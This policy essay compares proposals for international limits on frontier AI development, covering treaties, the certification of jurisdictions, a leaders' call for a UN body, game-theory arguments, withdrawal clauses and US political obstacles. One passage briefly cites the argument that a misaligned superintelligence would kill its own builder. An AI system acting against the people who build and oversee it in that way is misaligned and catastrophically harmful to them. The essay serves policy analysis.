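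The draft's main limits apply to the leading states too, unlike those of the nuclear treaty. The parties would still be unequal in governance, because the two founders would control changes to the rules. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement, saying that it reflects where power lies and keeps the treaty easy to amend. They also admit that the treaty would end the United States' technological lead, risk leaking secrets and mean giving up some benefits of AI.

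### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and audit whether each state's laws and regulators met them. Each state would still supervise its own companies, so international auditors would need much less access to laboratories. Trager and his colleagues excluded military AI because they expected arms control to be slower and harder.

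Any group of willing states could start the system, as long as some of them had large markets. Members would refuse to import products that contained or were made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting specialised chips to such jurisdictions. If Ghana were certified, it could buy chips and sell AI services to Germany, even with no frontier laboratory to regulate.

The proposal draws partly on the Financial Action Task Force's assessments of financial regulation and partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits governments, but individual states decide whom to admit to their airspace. In May 2021 the United States judged that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet the international standards. Mexican airlines, whatever their own safety records, could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones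 until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

Certifying AI regulators would be harder, because aviation inspectors can use decades of accident investigations to judge whether a rule works, while tests for dangerous AI abilities are still immature. The import ban could also be very hard to apply, because a customs officer looking at a Korean car can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

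### The September call for a UN institution

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre took a less demanding approach on 21 September 2026 with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a political commitment.

The world leaders' call for global oversight of frontier AI models asks developers to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the text does not create the institution or define the thresholds.

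At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen represents no single country. France was not among the 20, according to Hindustan Times and InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The InfoCom headline incorrectly gives the number of leaders as the number of countries. The United States, China and Britain were also absent. The United Arab Emirates signed, which matters because it is building data centres.

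The call stayed open, so France could have joined later. More than 30 leaders had endorsed it by 30 October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stubb favours a similar body within the UN, but told Politico that he had left its form open because some governments have reservations about the UN. ReGroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a UN Foundation newsletter, lists competing proposals already at the General Assembly that month: a UN convention from Türkiye, a framework convention from Singapore and global principles from Britain.

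AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, objects that negotiating a world agreement takes years while companies carry on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and computer-crime laws now, with heavy fines and the threat of prison for executives, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. His plan could start sooner, but a European fine would not give Kenya access to evaluators, which the call requests for countries in every region.

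### Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for each of the two rivals, the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that states can constrain both development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

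Whether restraint is rational depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. In an invented example, each country gets a payoff of 8 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. With no risk of catastrophe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that a catastrophe would cost each country 40, whichever of them caused it. The risk is 10 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do. The expected payoffs to one country become:

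| Its choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | −4 |
| Race | 6 | −6 |

Holding back is now better in both columns. But if a second racer added no risk, the bottom-right figure would be −2, and each country would want to race whenever it expected the other to. Each would then hold back only if it had good evidence that the other was doing the same, which is why the audits matter. A government that believed racing carried only a 2 per cent risk would value racing alone at 9.2 and have a reason to cheat. The two governments would therefore need a fairly similar view of the danger as well as a way to check each other.

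| Agreement | Who joins first | Who owes what | Treatment of outsiders | Who verifies | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | Most states give up the bomb; five keep it and promise to negotiate disarmament | Limits on nuclear trade, with exceptions | The International Atomic Energy Agency, mainly in non-nuclear states | Other states and the Security Council |
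| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China | Members stop large training runs and some research; the founders govern | Benefits for joining; sanctions, export controls and possibly disruption for refusing | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese checks | Members |
| Jurisdictional certification | Willing states, ideally with large markets | Each state regulates its companies to a common standard | No AI exports to members and no chips from them | An international body audits states; states check companies | Members through trade, and regulators at home |
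| Leaders' call | 20 countries and the European Commission | Developers should test; governments should coordinate and report | An invitation to endorse it | Independent evaluators, and perhaps a UN institution | Nobody under the call itself |
| Martin and Kelly's model | The United States and China | Both restrain frontier AI | The incentive argument concerns the two rivals | Independent auditors, alongside reporting | Each state's own interest, on the game-theory argument |

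### How a limit would end

A limit on training that is suitable in 2027 could be pointless or much too loose by 2032. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke examined specifies a goal that would end the whole treaty once met. Their exit rules mostly cover a party that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, and recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the limit. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would need to accept the conditions. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

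He leaves the conditions until later because nobody can yet write good ones. MIRI's researchers suggest waiting for a scientific consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work. But governments might disagree with a council of experts about how to weigh, say, mass unemployment against a small chance of extinction. A long period without AI incidents would be easier to check, but it would reveal little about the more powerful models that would follow, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

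The ozone treaties are a partial precedent. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research and cooperation. They agreed on binding cuts two years later in Montreal. Finke would instead set limits from the first day, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

Requiring the parties' approval protects them from a body that sets conditions too strictly or too loosely. But it also helps a state that wants to resume racing, which could reject every condition, refuse an extension and wait for the five years to run out. Developers could spend the last year buying chips and preparing data centres. Under Finke's plan, the states that most want the limit would have to win a vote to keep it, whereas the non-nuclear states gave up their periodic vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

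A party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this period on the risk that an outsider that had been far behind could acquire enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to exceed the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train.

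In practice the member would probably find out later. If it noticed the construction after two months and gave notice that day, it would be free in month six. The outsider would finish building in month four and, after a 90-day training run, have its model in month seven. A member that started an equally long run in month six would finish in month nine. The member might still have better algorithms or more chips, but the margin depends on detecting construction early. At the other extreme, the fastest planned gigawatt data centre takes 12 months to build, which would leave the member plenty of time.

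A short notice period also gives the remaining members little time to respond if one leaves for a bad reason. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally prevents a party from leaving unless all the others agree or the parties intended to allow it. A party could also try to rely on a fundamental change of circumstances, but it would have to show that the original circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and that the change had radically transformed its remaining duties. Finke thinks that an outsider about to overtake the members might qualify as such a change.

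### A capable state refuses to join

Suppose South Korea stays out of an agreement that includes Germany and Japan. A South Korean company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, skips outside testing and sells access to German and Japanese hospitals.

Under MIRI's draft, the training run itself would be the problem, so closing the German and Japanese markets would not be enough. Members could offer South Korea benefits for joining and, if it refused, cut off its chip supply and impose sanctions. South Korea could retaliate by withholding memory for AI chips. Members would have trouble defending sabotage of the data centre as a countermeasure, because South Korea would not have accepted the ban. An armed attack would need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

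Certification would close the two markets to all Korean AI companies, even any that had tested their models thoroughly. Those companies would have a strong reason to demand better regulation in Seoul. German and Japanese hospitals would have to replace their software, and Korean manufacturers might have to prove that they had not used the model.

The leaders' call would not stop the sale. Germany could rely on the EU's AI Act, while Japan would need its own law. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarises, want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to strengthen this approach by making access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

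Martin and Kelly's argument gives the United States and China a reason to hold back, but if they did, a Korean model could become more valuable. MIRI's researchers expect that if only those two countries stopped, the next closest competitor would catch up with today's frontier, probably within a couple of years.

If the United States stayed out, neither MIRI's draft nor a bargain between Washington and Beijing could take effect. Certification would require Germany and Japan to give up American AI and many products made with it, which they would be unlikely to accept. LaForge and Orr's condition would be easier to apply, because it could admit an OpenAI model that passed the tests even though Washington had joined no agreement. OpenAI would probably agree to the tests to keep its customers in those countries. But the tests would not cover a model that the company trained and used only inside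 the United States.

### The Trump administration's objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. He argued that progress depended on national independence and sovereignty, not bureaucratic management. He took a similar position there a year later. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes President Trump as strongly opposed to binding AI regulation and to deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

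MIRI's researchers can reply that their draft gives the United States a founding seat on the council instead of putting the country under a UN agency, but they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. Certification leaves regulation to each state, but members would judge American law and could shut out American products, which Washington would surely resent. Stubb leaves the institution's form open and argues that safeguards would serve American interests. Martin and Kelly also appeal to those interests, which may suit this administration better than an appeal to international duty.

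Jeremie Harris, a founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty has no chance because the Senate must approve it. The president would first have to submit the treaty, and approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all vote. Democrats will have 56 seats, according to Wiblin, so they would need 11 Republicans. But the United States can also join some agreements by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 when Congress approved the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. A president who wanted a deal after a disaster, as Harris expects, could therefore try legislation instead.

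### Fears of a permanent second class

In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid" because it let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. An AI treaty could provoke the same complaint if it let today's AI leaders keep their models while others stopped. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress.

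The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how such a ranking can undermine an agreement. It allowed Britain and the United States five tonnes of battleships each for every three that Japan could have. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

MIRI's draft avoids a permanent ratio by applying the same ceiling to everyone, and the leading states would give up the most. This addresses China's concerns better than those of Ghana, which would have no initial seat on the council. Certification is open to any state that meets the standard, but a poor country may struggle to pay for a competent regulator. The leaders' call addresses this problem directly by asking for shared expertise and evaluation capacity, but it includes no funding. Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint could reassure China that it would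 not be the only one holding back. It is less relevant to states that have no frontier laboratories and want a share of the technology.

### Would the leaders limit themselves?

Developers who want to slow AI down often reject a halt. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he instead proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

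*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, argues that superintelligence differs from a nuclear weapon because a misaligned one would kill its builder too. A government that accepts this would see nothing to gain from winning the race. But the argument will not persuade a government that trusts its own laboratories to control the system, so it depends on the open scientific question of whether they could.

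Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes a related agreement, meant to make cheating physically difficult. Production of chips that can train models would stop, and only chips built to run approved models would be allowed. Governments would phase out the older chips. Both countries could still earn money from existing AI, and a pause might last a decade or more. But they would have to agree to the pause while each still owned a large stock of training chips.

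Under certification, leading states would accept standards rather than a halt, and would gain access to markets in return. The leaders' call would require still less of them, since its organisers deliberately did not seek a pause. Martin and Kelly's reason for accepting limits is that the rival accepts them too.

The United States might be able to begin a temporary slowdown without waiting for China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also get it six months later, so the gap might barely change. MIRI's researchers are more pessimistic, and expect a Chinese company to catch up only about six months into an American pause.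 The two estimates are compatible because ChinaTalk's is for a slowdown and MIRI's is for a complete stop. A halt lasting decades would need the participation of China and eventually of everyone else who could build a frontier model.
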